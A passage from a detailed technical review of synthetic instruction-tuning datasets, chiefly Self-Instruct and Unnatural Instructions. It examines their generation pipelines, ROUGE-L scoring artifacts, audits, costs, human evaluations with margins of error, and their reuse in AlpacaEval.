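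Training on wrong outputs can seriously damage a model that is already good. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, on data with varying shares of incorrect answers. With just 10% incorrect, the model's technical performance and safety both dropped sharply. Much of the contrast with Self-Instruct is probably because untuned GPT-3 didn't yet answer requests reliably, while GPT-4o did and could only get worse by imitating bad answers. The error rate that was tolerable for a base model in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how many errors are acceptable when fine-tuning a current assistant.

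Errors in the training answers also hurt GPT-3's performance. Wang (2025), in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, reports that replacing GPT-3's own answers in the training data with those of text-davinci-003 raised the share of top-rated responses to 252 user-oriented instructions from 44.4% to 54.4%.

### Results on the Super-NaturalInstructions test

Wang and colleagues tested the tuned model on the 119 English test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, giving it a definition of each task but no worked examples. They compared it with text-davinci-001 because OpenAI had trained that model with supervised learning on human-written answers, a method close to their own.

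| Model | Further training data | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI's private data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct | 51.6 |

Self-Instruct came within a point of OpenAI's model without using customers' prompts or paid labelers. It also scored two points higher than a model trained on T0's data, which volunteers had written by hand. That comparison used 50,000 T0 examples to roughly match the number of generated instructions.

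The near-tie with text-davinci-001 is weaker evidence about real user prompts than it looks, because gains on this benchmark leveled off after a few hundred of Self-Instruct's more than 50,000 instructions. Models can evidently learn what the benchmark measures from very little data, so two models can score the same even if one has learned far more about what users want.

### The stopping problem

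The paper's abstract describes the rise from 6.8 to 39.9 as a "33% absolute improvement". This is a gain of 33.1 points on the 100-point ROUGE-L scale, and it does not mean that GPT-3 solved a third more of the tasks. Some of those points come only from ending the answer at the right place.

Wang and colleagues allowed each model up to 1,024 tokens and set no stop sequence, a string that makes OpenAI's system cut off the output. Untuned GPT-3 often failed to stop. Their rating guide for a separate human evaluation describes a typical failure in which GPT-3 gives a valid answer and then continues with something irrelevant.

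ROUGE-L penalizes this heavily. Suppose that the reference answer has 5 words, and a model gives exactly those words followed by 95 others that don't match. All of the reference appears in the output, but only 5% of the output matches the reference:

P = 5/100 = 0.05 and R = 5/5 = 1, so ROUGE-L = (2 × 0.05 × 1) / (0.05 + 1) ≈ 0.10.

A correct answer thus earns about a tenth of the credit it would have earned if the model had stopped there. If the reference is a one-word label, as in many of the test tasks, the right label followed by 99 other words scores 0.02. *ROUGE* allows different weights for P and R, so the penalty can vary. The summarization contests of the time counted only R, which would give the 100-word answer a perfect score.

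GPT-3's score of 6.8 seems to greatly understate what it could do. In the Super-NaturalInstructions paper, Wang and colleagues found that copying the input scores 14.2 on these tasks, more than twice as much. The 11-billion-parameter T5, adapted to continue text but not tuned on instructions, scored 25.7 when given only the task definitions. T5 has about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, so it is unlikely to have understood the tasks so much better.

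The Self-Instruct paper doesn't report a score for GPT-3 with its outputs trimmed, so we don't know how much of the 33.1 points comes from stopping. Hewitt and colleagues later got an indication by combining Llama-2-7B's token probabilities with three handwritten rules, without further training. One rule raises the probability of ending as the answer gets longer, another penalizes repeated tokens, and the third adjusts the probabilities of 15 particular words. Together they increased the model's win rate against an instruction-tuned version from 2.4% to 24.4%. Without the ending rule it reached only 10.4%, the largest drop from removing any one rule. These are win rates on chat-style requests, so they don't convert into ROUGE-L points. Still, a model can appear to have learned to follow instructions when it has mainly learned to stop and to avoid repeating itself.

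Comparing the Self-Instruct model with GPT-3 tuned on T0's data largely avoids this problem, because both had trained on thousands of answers that end. The comparison with text-davinci-001 largely avoids it too. The small differences between tuned models are therefore better evidence about the data than the 33-point jump is.

### GPT-3's other score of 45.0

Super-NaturalInstructions reported a score of 45.0 for untuned GPT-3 on the same 119 tasks. This is higher than the 39.9 GPT-3 reached after Self-Instruct tuning, but the two tests differed in several ways.

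| | Earlier test | Self-Instruct test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Definition and two solved examples | Definition only |
| Output limit | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Instances per task | 20 | 100 |
| Untuned GPT-3 | 45.0 | 6.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | 52.1 | 40.8 |

The number of instances affects the precision of the scores but can't explain a gap of 38 points. The shorter limit can't explain much of it either. An output of 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words, is still long enough to reduce the score of a correct five-word answer to about 0.10. Most of the difference must come from the two examples, unless the researchers trimmed GPT-3's outputs in a way they don't describe. The examples clarify the task and show how long an answer should be.

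GPT-3 could therefore already do much of what the benchmark requires before any tuning, if the prompt showed it what form an answer should take. After tuning with Self-Instruct, it performed similarly well with only a plain instruction.

The tuned model was tested without examples, so the scores don't show that two examples work better than Self-Instruct. Examples would probably have raised its score too, as they raised text-davinci-001's by 11 points. The scores also don't show whether Self-Instruct gave GPT-3 any new ability. Testing this would require giving the tuned and untuned models the same two examples and the same output limit. People who build a dataset should evaluate it with this comparison, because a base model given only an instruction is too easy to beat.

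### Adding generated data to human-written tasks

Adding the Self-Instruct data to Super-NaturalInstructions when training GPT-3 raised its score from 49.5 to 51.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that the generated data complement the human-written tasks. The gain probably came from the new kinds of instruction, since extra examples of the same tasks had done little for Tk-Instruct, though the training set also more than doubled in size, which could explain the gain instead. Two points is a modest gain, and the researchers give no margin of error, but the test closely matches the human-written data and hardly resembles the generated data.

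### Rare tasks, model size and bias

GPT-3 mostly generates text that its pretraining made likely. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the gains from Self-Instruct to be largest for tasks that are common in the pretraining text and smaller for unusual or creative ones, although they did not test this. The bias toward likely text is a serious limitation for a substitute for user prompts, because real users make rare requests that GPT-3 will seldom generate. The ROUGE-L filter can't supply these missing requests because it only removes instructions.

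The researchers also suspected that the method would work best with large models. *Ensemble-Instruct* (2023) notes that such pipelines had relied on models with at least 65 billion parameters, and adapts the approach to models with 10 to 40 billion. It simplifies how the models write instructions, has several different models answer each one, and uses those answers to select good examples. This suggests that smaller models can generate instruction data if their output is checked more.

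The third concern in Self-Instruct is bias. Generated instructions return to the pool and appear in later prompts, so stereotypes in the model's output could become more common with each round. Keeping six human-written instructions in every prompt may slow this. Self-Instruct does not measure social bias, but treats the unbalanced labels as a sign of the same problem, since GPT-3's tendencies had determined which inputs it generated.

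More recently, *BARE* (2025) found a reason to keep using untuned generators. Base models almost always produced more diverse synthetic data than instruction-tuned models, even though they were sampled at a lower temperature, which normally reduces variety. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B also produced more varied data than GPT-4o with nearly every prompting method tested. The tuned models followed directions better, and their output looked more like high-quality real data. BARE therefore drafts the data with a base model and improves it with a tuned one.

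## Generating instructions with an already tuned model: Unnatural Instructions

Self-Instruct used an untuned GPT-3 throughout, and the model's answers were the weakest part of the data. At about the same time, *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) generated instruction data in a similar way with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. A model trained on this data did about as well as the same model trained on an equal amount of Super-NaturalInstructions data. But this result doesn't show that a developer can do without human data, because text-davinci-002 had learned from people's answers and ratings, and the method may depend on that data OpenAI had already collected.

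### From 15 examples to 240,670

The process starts from 15 examples in the Super-NaturalInstructions training set, in five groups of three. Honovich and colleagues estimate that a person could write that many in about an hour. One group has a multiple-choice science question about bicycles, a request to turn a negative review into a positive one, and a task of deciding whether two lines of a conversation are consecutive. These are research tasks, whereas most of Self-Instruct's 175 seeds were closer to what a user might ask.

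Each example has an instruction, an input and a constraints field, which lists the permitted answers or contains "None". A program puts one group into a prompt as Examples 1 to 3 and adds the heading "Example 4". text-davinci-002 then continues the pattern. Given the group above, it once wrote a task to suggest conversation starters based on someone's profile, and included a profile of a violinist named Yvonne as the input.

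The five prompts never change, so the variety has to come from sampling. The researchers used nucleus sampling with p = 0.99, meaning the model samples each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 99%, which excludes only the least likely tokens. Self-Instruct, which drew new examples for each prompt, used a p of 0.5. A program then discards examples that lack a field, copy the prompt, or have the same instruction and input as another example, but it does not check for near-copies.

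The model writes the output in response to a separate request, which contains the new instruction, input and constraints followed by "Output:". Here it uses greedy decoding, always taking the most likely token. The program drops examples with empty outputs, which leaves 68,478, and deletes the constraints field from those that remain.

Because these examples all follow the Super-NaturalInstructions format, the researchers also had a language model reword each instruction twice. The prompt includes two instructions with looser versions, one of which begins "My college roommate asked me what this article means". A formal task about classifying recipes, for example, became a plain question with the recipe in the middle of the sentence. Two rewordings per example would give about 205,000 examples in all, but the total reached 240,670 because examples with the same instruction could also use each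 other's rewordings. Some of the rewordings in the prompts came from PromptSource, the human-written collection behind T0, so the process used slightly more human writing than the 15 seeds.

### What each choice contributed

To test their choices, Honovich and colleagues generated 2,000 examples with each version of the process and trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on each set. They scored each model on 1,000 examples from 100 of the Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks. The scores are ROUGE-L, averaged over three training runs.

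| Choice | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Numbered examples | 48.7 |
| | Field names only | 47.5 |
| | Introduction and a closing command | 46.9 |
| Constraints field | Used for tasks and outputs | 46.9 |
| | Used for tasks only | 43.9 |
| | Left out | 41.7 |
| Writing the output | In a separate step | 46.9 |
| | Together with the task | 45.2 |
| Seed group | Best of the five | 46.9 |
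| | Equal mix of all five | 46.1 |
| | Worst of the five | 41.9 |

The final dataset used numbered examples, but the other tests used the prompt with the closing command, so their baseline is 46.9.

The constraints field made the largest difference, although the seed instructions already stated the permitted answers. Repeating them just before the output apparently helped text-davinci-002 answer in the right form. Yin and colleagues similarly found that the list of labels was the most useful part of a task definition.

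Constraints may also explain the one weak seed group. The other four scored within a point of each other. With the weak group, the model wrote "None" in the constraints field for 1,376 of 2,000 examples, compared with 28 to 880 for the others. Honovich and colleagues point out that only one of the weak group's three seeds had constraints. However, the paper prints two versions of the bicycle group, one of which also has only one constrained seed, and the bicycle group scored 46.0. Mixing the groups did no better than using a good one, so mixing mainly protects against choosing a weak group.

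Generating the task and the output together lowered the score by 1.7 points, probably because the model then had to sample its answer as randomly as the task. The closing command, "Write instructions and inputs for other textual tasks", also did slightly worse than a numbered list, even though the generator had been trained to follow commands. The researchers suggest that the command interrupted the pattern. Current assistants may respond differently, so the two formats are worth comparing again with any new generator.

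### The audit

The researchers checked 200 of the core examples by hand and found 113 correct (56.5%). Of the rest, 9 had an incomprehensible instruction, 35 had an input that didn't fit the instruction, and 43 had a wrong output.

Some of the judgments are debatable. The auditors marked "False" as the wrong answer to whether Santa Claus lives at the North Pole. They also described one faulty example as still informative. Its clue is "This capital city is on two different continents", and its output is "Istanbul, Turkey". They objected only that the input lacked the promised list of countries and capitals, even though Istanbul isn't a capital.

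In Self-Instruct's audit, 54% of examples were fully valid, so the tuned generator doesn't seem to have produced much cleaner data. The tuned model's answers were correct in 113 of the 156 cases where the task made sense, or 72%. For untuned GPT-3, the figure is at least 68%, since 79% of its inputs were appropriate and 54% of its examples were valid in every part. Different people did the two audits by different standards, so a gap of a few points means little.

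The 200 examples covered 117 types of task, 85 of which appeared only once. About 43% (85/200) of the full set belongs to types the sample missed, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to infer unseen categories from a sample. This share depends on how finely the researchers divided the tasks. They also compared 10,000 random pairs of inputs using BERTScore, which measures similarity with a neural network instead of counting shared words. The inputs were less alike than those in Super-NaturalInstructions.

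This is good evidence of diversity, but it doesn't show that users would request these tasks. The most common types were question answering, sentiment analysis, arithmetic and geometry. None of the top ten was open-ended writing, the largest category among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted.

### The matched comparison

Honovich and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on 64,000 examples from each collection with the same settings. They tested the resulting models on LMentry, which covers basic language abilities, and on BIG-bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, using both the original format and a version rewritten as questions with instructions.

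| Training data | Examples | Super-NaturalInstructions | T0's test tasks | BIG-bench Hard, original | BIG-bench Hard, questions | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 20.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 64,000 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 29.7 | 34.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 64,000 | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 29.5 | 42.0 |
| The same, with paraphrases | 240,670 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 29.4 | 50.7 |

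Unnatural Instructions was generated almost automatically. A model trained on it scored about two points lower on the human-written collection's own test than a model trained on the same amount of human-written data, but more than seven points higher on LMentry.

Much of the advantage seems to come from format. On BIG-bench Hard, models trained on the three datasets score almost the same when the tasks are written as questions with clear instructions, but their scores range from 10.2 to 28.1 on the same tasks in their original format. The models could probably do the tasks about equally well but differed in how well they handled unfamiliar wording.

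Paraphrasing followed the same pattern. It raised the score on LMentry by almost nine points but lowered it on Super-NaturalInstructions by more than two, because the original examples imitate that benchmark's style. The paraphrased set is nearly four times as large, which could explain some of the gain, but paraphrases also helped on LMentry when the researchers held the number of examples constant. The validation set from the earlier tests consists of Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, so a builder who relied on it might have rejected paraphrasing. Validation prompts should therefore match how the intended users write.

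The paper's abstract also reports that training on the generated data gives better results than Tk-Instruct, but this comparison is weaker evidence. Tk-Instruct scored 45.6 on the Super-NaturalInstructions test without worked examples, while the researchers' own model, trained on the same collection, scored 54.0. This 8.4-point difference comes from the training settings, the starting version of T5 and the choice of examples, and it is larger than any gap between the two datasets on that test.

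Even the matched comparison changes both the instructions and the source of the outputs. Super-NaturalInstructions takes its outputs from existing datasets, whereas text-davinci-002 wrote both the instructions and the outputs for Unnatural Instructions. We can't tell how much of the LMentry gain comes from the new instructions and how much from a strong model's way of answering.

### What the data cost

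Honovich and colleagues estimate that generation cost $0.02 per example for the core set and $0.01 for the expanded set, at OpenAI's prices in December 2022. For human-written examples, they assumed $0.50 each, the low end of a published range of $0.50 to $1.00. At $0.02 each, 64,000 generated examples cost $1,280, the same as 2,560 human-written ones. When they compared the two at equal cost, the generated data gave better results on every benchmark, including the Super-NaturalInstructions test.

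That last result depends on the assumed price of human examples. If they also cost $0.02 each, the two datasets would be the same size again, and the model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions would score higher on that dataset's own test. The result must therefore reverse at some price between $0.02 and $0.50. On LMentry, the model trained on generated data scores higher even when the datasets are the same size, so the price affects only the margin.

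Super-NaturalInstructions also did not cost $0.50 per example, because its contributors mostly converted existing datasets, and one new task could bring thousands of examples. Both collections are now free to download, so the estimate is more relevant to someone who needs new examples and would otherwise hire people to write them. Allowing for errors, a correct generated example costs about $0.02 / 0.565 ≈ $0.035, still far below $0.50, but that price does not include separating the correct examples from the others.

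Nobody can repeat the process exactly, because OpenAI told developers to replace text-davinci-002 by January 4, 2024.

### When untuned GPT-3 writes the data

The researchers also replaced text-davinci-002 with untuned GPT-3, first to write only the tasks and then to write both the tasks and the outputs. They again trained T5 on 2,000 examples and evaluated it on the validation tasks.

| Writer of instructions and inputs | Writer of outputs | Score |
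|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

Having GPT-3 write the tasks lowered T5's score by 4.5 points, about as much as using the worst seed group. Having GPT-3 write the outputs too lowered it by another 40. T5 scored 24.3 on the benchmark's test tasks with no tuning at all, so training on GPT-3's outputs probably made it worse. Honovich and colleagues conclude that writing outputs seems to require some instruction tuning. But in Self-Instruct, GPT-3 wrote all the outputs it was trained on, and its score still rose from 6.8 to 39.9.

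The most likely explanation for the score of 4.1 is that the model often produced the correct answer but didn't stop there. The researchers found that many of GPT-3's outputs began with the correct answer and then continued with repetition or irrelevant text, and T5 learned to do the same. They cut training outputs at 128 tokens, but that still leaves room for enough extra text to reduce a correct short answer's ROUGE-L score to between 2 and 10 out of 100.

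Self-Instruct had several safeguards against this. Its prompt for writing outputs contained solved examples, which showed GPT-3 where an answer ends. OpenAI's system stopped the generation if GPT-3 wrote "Task:" to begin a new task. The presence penalty discouraged repetition. In the Unnatural Instructions test, the prompt contained only one unsolved task followed by "Output:". *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) also found that examples make a large difference to this model. On some datasets, GPT-3 gave no usable answers without examples, but did when given three.

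Filtering probably mattered less. Honovich and colleagues removed only empty outputs, but Self-Instruct's stricter rules would also have kept a correct answer followed by a page of nonsense.

The trained models also differed. Self-Instruct tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on its full dataset for two epochs. The T5 in this test was trained on its 2,000 examples for about 12 epochs (1,500 steps of 16 examples), so it could easily have learned their flaws. Still, the same T5 reached 44.2 on GPT-3's tasks when text-davinci-002 wrote the outputs, so neither its size nor its training schedule can explain the collapse.

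No one has yet tested the Unnatural Instructions process with GPT-3 given solved examples and a stop sequence. The researchers mention that cleaning up the outputs might help, but left it for future work. Until someone runs that test, 4.1 is best read as the result of using an untuned model without showing it how to finish, not as evidence that such a model cannot write useful answers.

The test is also weak evidence about which model writes better instructions for a large dataset, because narrowness is less of a problem in 2,000 examples. More recent work suggests that tuned models repeat themselves more as the set grows. *EPSVec* (2026) found that a tuned model's movie reviews had far fewer distinct three-word openings than real ones, and that the proportion of unique openings fell quickly as the model wrote more. In *Think Less, Label Better* (2025), the average similarity between generated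 telecommunications questions was 0.35 for a base model and 0.65 for a tuned one. Combining the two kinds of model gave broader coverage but required heavier filtering. In *BARE*, using such a combination instead of a tuned generator raised the trained model's accuracy by up to 18.4%.

### What text-davinci-002 had learned from people

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised training on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI has taken down the page for researchers that listed its models' training methods, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entry for this model. OpenAI used RLHF for text-davinci-003, but not for text-davinci-002.

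Ye and colleagues report that the same index lists text-davinci-002 as built on code-davinci-002, a newer model trained on both text and code. Replacing text-davinci-002 with GPT-3 therefore changed the base model as well as the tuning, and the losses of 4.5 and 40 points reflect both changes.

The generator's training thus included human answers and ratings, which is documented, and probably customers' prompts, for which the evidence is indirect. The models that OpenAI offered in January 2022 used the same feedback data as the InstructGPT paper, including customers' prompts, but text-davinci-002 came out later. According to a Chinese copy of the index, CSDN's *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, models trained by the same method could have different training data, because OpenAI used the best datasets it had at the time. Wang and colleagues, who had no inside access, state that OpenAI's newer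 models had trained on the latest user data. Ye and colleagues could not determine from OpenAI's documents which tasks it had used.

According to the Chinese copy, FeedME models learned from the best outputs of all OpenAI's models. If these included the RLHF models from the InstructGPT paper, text-davinci-002 also learned from the outputs of models trained on more than 31,000 customer prompts.

If users' data reached Unnatural Instructions, it probably affected the answers more than the tasks. The tasks imitate 15 research examples, and GPT-3 could write them almost as well as the tuned model. But in this setup GPT-3 didn't reliably give an answer and then stop, which OpenAI's labelers had demonstrated thousands of times. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe Unnatural Instructions as distillation from a tuned model. The price of $0.02 per example doesn't include the labelers' work.

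Relying on an already tuned model could also have inflated the score of 51.9 on Super-NaturalInstructions. Wang and colleagues suspected that text-davinci-002 had seen the test set, and if it had, some of what it learned there could have passed into the generated data. This wouldn't explain the gains on LMentry.

Where the generator learned to answer matters a great deal when someone uses the dataset as evidence that real prompts are unnecessary. Self-Instruct is a cleaner test of that claim than Unnatural Instructions because its generator had no instruction tuning. The difference may not matter to someone who only needs a working dataset.

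### The two methods compared

| Choice | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Untuned GPT-3 | text-davinci-002, tuned by OpenAI |
| Seeds | 175 tasks written for the project | 15 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions |
| Prompt for new tasks | Eight instructions, redrawn each time | Three examples, in five fixed groups |
| Sampling of new tasks | Temperature 0.7, p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
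| Writing the output | Same step as the input, with solved examples | Separate step, without solved examples |
| Help with the form of the answer | Label written first in classification tasks | Constraints field |
| Removal of repeats | ROUGE-L must be below 0.7 | Exact duplicates only |
| Variety of format | A few fixed layouts | Paraphrases written by a model |
| Size | 82,439 examples | 68,478 examples, or 240,670 with paraphrases |
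| Approximate cost of generation | $600 | $1,400, or $2,400 with paraphrases |
| Fully correct in the audit | 54% | 56.5% |
| Model trained on the data | The same GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | T5, 11 billion parameters |

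## Judging the results against InstructGPT on user-oriented instructions

GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data nearly tied with text-davinci-001 on the Super-NaturalInstructions test, but that test consists mostly of research tasks with short answers. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote 252 new instructions with users in mind and rated the models' answers by hand. The Self-Instruct model again finished just behind text-davinci-001 and far ahead of GPT-3 tuned on public research datasets. This result is more relevant to someone building an assistant, but the test is small, and researchers wrote its instructions, not users.

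### The instructions and the raters

Some of the Self-Instruct researchers first listed areas where a language model might be useful, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. They then wrote instructions for each area and gave every instruction one example and a target answer. They deliberately varied the format, so some answers need bullet points, tables, code or equations.

| Instruction | Input | Target answer | Model's answer | Rating |
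|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give students tips for controlling their nerves during class presentations | None | A paragraph recommending research, organization and rehearsal | Five tips, such as practicing in front of friends and family | A |
| Write a Jira ticket (a work request in a project-tracking program) | "New Employee onboarding" | A title and a list of jobs, such as preparing a desk and creating accounts | An email asking a manager how onboarding works | D |

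An A means the answer is valid and satisfying, and a B means it is acceptable with minor errors. A C means it responds to the instruction but has significant errors, and a D means it is irrelevant or invalid.

An answer could get a lower grade for continuing too long. One instruction was to complete the saying that begins "two things are infinite". The answer "the universe and human stupidity" got a B, while the same words followed by a repeated line about schooling got a C.

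Two of the people who wrote the instructions rated the answers. They agreed on standards beforehand, then worked independently from a spreadsheet that listed the answers in random order without the models' names. The published results come from one rater, and Wang and colleagues report that the other's ratings showed the same trends.

The Self-Instruct paper measures agreement between its two raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. For the four grades, kappa is 0.57 in the main text and 0.58 in the appendix. It rises to 0.75 when the grades are reduced to whether an answer is acceptable (A or B). The rater whose grades were published accepted about 54% of all answers. If the other rater accepted a similar share, a kappa of 0.75 means they disagreed on about one answer in eight.

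### The results

| Model | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 44 | 31 | 59 | 118 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 | 41.3% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct | 83 | 54 | 84 | 31 | 54.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 | 63.9% |
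| text-davinci-001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 | 68.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 168 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 82.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 192 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 88.1% |

The paper's abstract describes the Self-Instruct model as 5% behind text-davinci-001. This is the 4.8-percentage-point difference between their 161 and 173 acceptable answers. If only A grades are counted, the gap is 6.3 points.

As on the academic test, the untuned GPT-3 had no stop sequence, so the other tuned versions are a better comparison for the Self-Instruct version. The Self-Instruct version gave 57 more acceptable answers than the Super-NaturalInstructions version and 86 more than the T0 version.

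### The choice of text-davinci-001

Wang and colleagues again focus on text-davinci-001, whose supervised training was closest to their own method. Newer versions had other advantages, such as training on code, recent user requests or reinforcement learning, and the effects of these are hard to separate.

A supervised model is a reasonable baseline for comparing training data, but this comparison leaves out most of what OpenAI did with its customers' prompts, which it used mainly for the reward model and reinforcement learning. Similar results to a supervised model are therefore weak evidence that synthetic prompts could replace real ones in those later stages.

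It also makes the goal fairly easy to reach. The Self-Instruct model was about 19 points behind text-davinci-002 and 24 behind text-davinci-003, both of which OpenAI was already offering in 2022. By the spring of 2023, matching text-davinci-001 was no longer much of an achievement. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers compared several models with text-davinci-003. They preferred text-davinci-001's answer only 32.5% of the time, but they preferred the answer of a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 10,000 synthetic examples 44.3% of the time.

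### How much the five-point gap means

The Self-Instruct paper gives no margin of error for these results, but the counts are enough to work one out. Treat the 252 instructions as a random sample of those the researchers might have written. The 95% margin for the difference between success rates of 63.9% and 68.7% is then

1.96 × √[(0.639 × 0.361 + 0.687 × 0.313) / 252] ≈ 0.082,

or about 8 points. The data are therefore compatible with a 13-point lead for text-davinci-001 and also with a 3-point lead for the Self-Instruct model. The test was too small to show which was better, which is different from showing that they were equally good. By the same formula, a gap of this size would exceed its margin only with about 750 instructions. The Self-Instruct model's lead of nearly 23 points over the Super-NaturalInstructions version is far outside the margin.

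The formula treats the two models as if they had answered different instructions. Because they answered the same ones, a paired comparison would be more precise. It uses only the instructions on which one model succeeded and the other failed, and tests whether they favor one model by more than chance would explain. If the models' successes were independent, they would be expected to differ on about 113 of the 252 instructions. The true number is probably lower, since some instructions are hard for any model. But text-davinci-001's 12-instruction lead over the Self-Instruct model would be statistically significant only if they differed on fewer than about 40.

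The published totals don't show how many there were. Anyone who runs a test like this should keep the rating of every answer and report the paired result, which takes no extra work. Neither calculation accounts for the raters' inconsistency or the possibility that other researchers would have written different instructions.

### More instructions and better answers

Wang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on samples of the generated data and rated the resulting models' answers to the same 252 instructions. When the model was tuned on only the 175 human-written seed tasks, 31.0% of its answers got an A. Larger samples raised this to 36.9% and then 43.7%, and the full set of 52,445 instructions raised it to 44.4%. The researchers say that improvement nearly stopped after about 16,000 instructions, less than a third of the set. On the Super-NaturalInstructions test, gains leveled off much earlier,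 after a few hundred instructions.

GPT-3 tuned on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions got an A on 29.4% of the instructions, about the same as GPT-3 tuned on only the 175 seed tasks, which a few researchers had written with users in mind. Adding the generated data raised the seed-only result by 13 points. Much of Self-Instruct's advantage over the academic collections may come from the kinds of tasks in the seeds. It makes sense for builders to train on the seeds alone first, because this costs very little and shows how much the generated instructions contribute.

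Having text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs raised the share of A grades to 54.4%, a gain of 10 points with a margin of error of nearly 9. Only the answers changed, so the gain did not come from better prompts. It put the tuned GPT-3 slightly ahead of text-davinci-001, whose share was 50.8%, but this required distilling a model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

### Why the two tests disagree

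The models come out in a very different order on the academic test.

| Model | Super-NaturalInstructions test (ROUGE-L) | 252 instructions (A or B) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 37.9 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct | 39.9 | 63.9% |
| text-davinci-001 | 40.8 | 68.7% |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 41.3% |
| GPT-3 tuned on both | 51.6 | 54.4% |

A model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions leads by almost 10 points on that dataset's own test but trails by 23 on the user-oriented instructions. OpenAI had seen a similar reversal when it compared InstructGPT with models tuned on FLAN and T0.

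The results most likely reverse because models learn the answer style of their training data. Research tasks have long definitions and usually call for a label or a short phrase, so a model trained on thousands of them learns to answer that way. Such answers work for textual entailment but not for a request to plan a road trip. The scoring also differs, since ROUGE-L measures overlap with the wording of a reference answer, while the raters accepted any good answer. No one has rated both sets of answers by the same method, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal comes from scoring.

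In the last row, adding Super-NaturalInstructions to the Self-Instruct data gave the best result on the academic test but lowered the share of acceptable answers on the user-oriented test by 9.5 points, slightly more than the margin of error. Choosing training data by the academic benchmark alone would therefore have produced a worse assistant.

### Written for users, not by them

The 252 user-oriented instructions are not real user prompts, and some read more like dataset tasks. One is to translate a first-order logic formula into English. Another is to list "the pros and cons of the given decision", with a remote-working policy as a separate input. Someone using a chatbot would probably just ask for the pros and cons of remote working.

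Polished wording alone doesn't reliably show that a prompt is artificial. For *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a paper on measuring models' political stance, annotators ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. They were instructed not to count formality against a prompt, because many real requests for writing help are formal and detailed.

Self-Instruct chose the areas for its user-oriented instructions by brainstorming, so the set doesn't show how often people ask for each thing. This gap matters more than the wording of the instructions, because a model could do well on the set and still be poor at the requests that make up most of its traffic.

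The set may also favor Self-Instruct a little. The people who wrote it came from the same small group that had written the seed tasks, and the seeds resemble these instructions more than the academic test (an average ROUGE-L of 0.34 with the closest match, compared with 0.21). This isn't leakage in the usual sense, since the only instruction that appears in both is "answer the following question", with different questions. But GPT-3 was fine-tuned and tested on one group's idea of what users want, while text-davinci-001 was trained partly on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The gap between the two models might have been wider on those customers' prompts.

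### From 252 instructions to AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues later combined the user-oriented instructions with four other public test sets. The combined set became the prompts for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a reference model's.

| Source | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 31% |
| Open Assistant | 188 | 23% |
| Koala | 156 | 19% |
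| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 129 | 16% |
| Vicuna | 80 | 10% |
| Total | 805 | |

Almost a third of AlpacaEval consists of instructions that the Self-Instruct researchers wrote for their own paper. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) also reused up to 100 of them in *HELM Instruct*. They found that GPT-4's ratings of individual answers correlated only moderately with crowdworkers' ratings (0.56 and 0.66 on two platforms), but that average ratings over a whole set of prompts correlated at 0.85 to 0.90. It is therefore safer to replace human raters with a model when computing a benchmark score than when judging a single answer.

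Dubois and colleagues also checked their set against real prompts. They had run a public demo of the Alpaca model, but its terms of use didn't allow them to release what people typed. They picked 200 of the demo's prompts by hand, leaving out personal information, unsafe requests and questions about the chatbot itself, and scored 11 systems on both sets. The win rates matched closely, with an r² of 0.97. (An r² of 1 would mean that one set of win rates predicts the other perfectly.)

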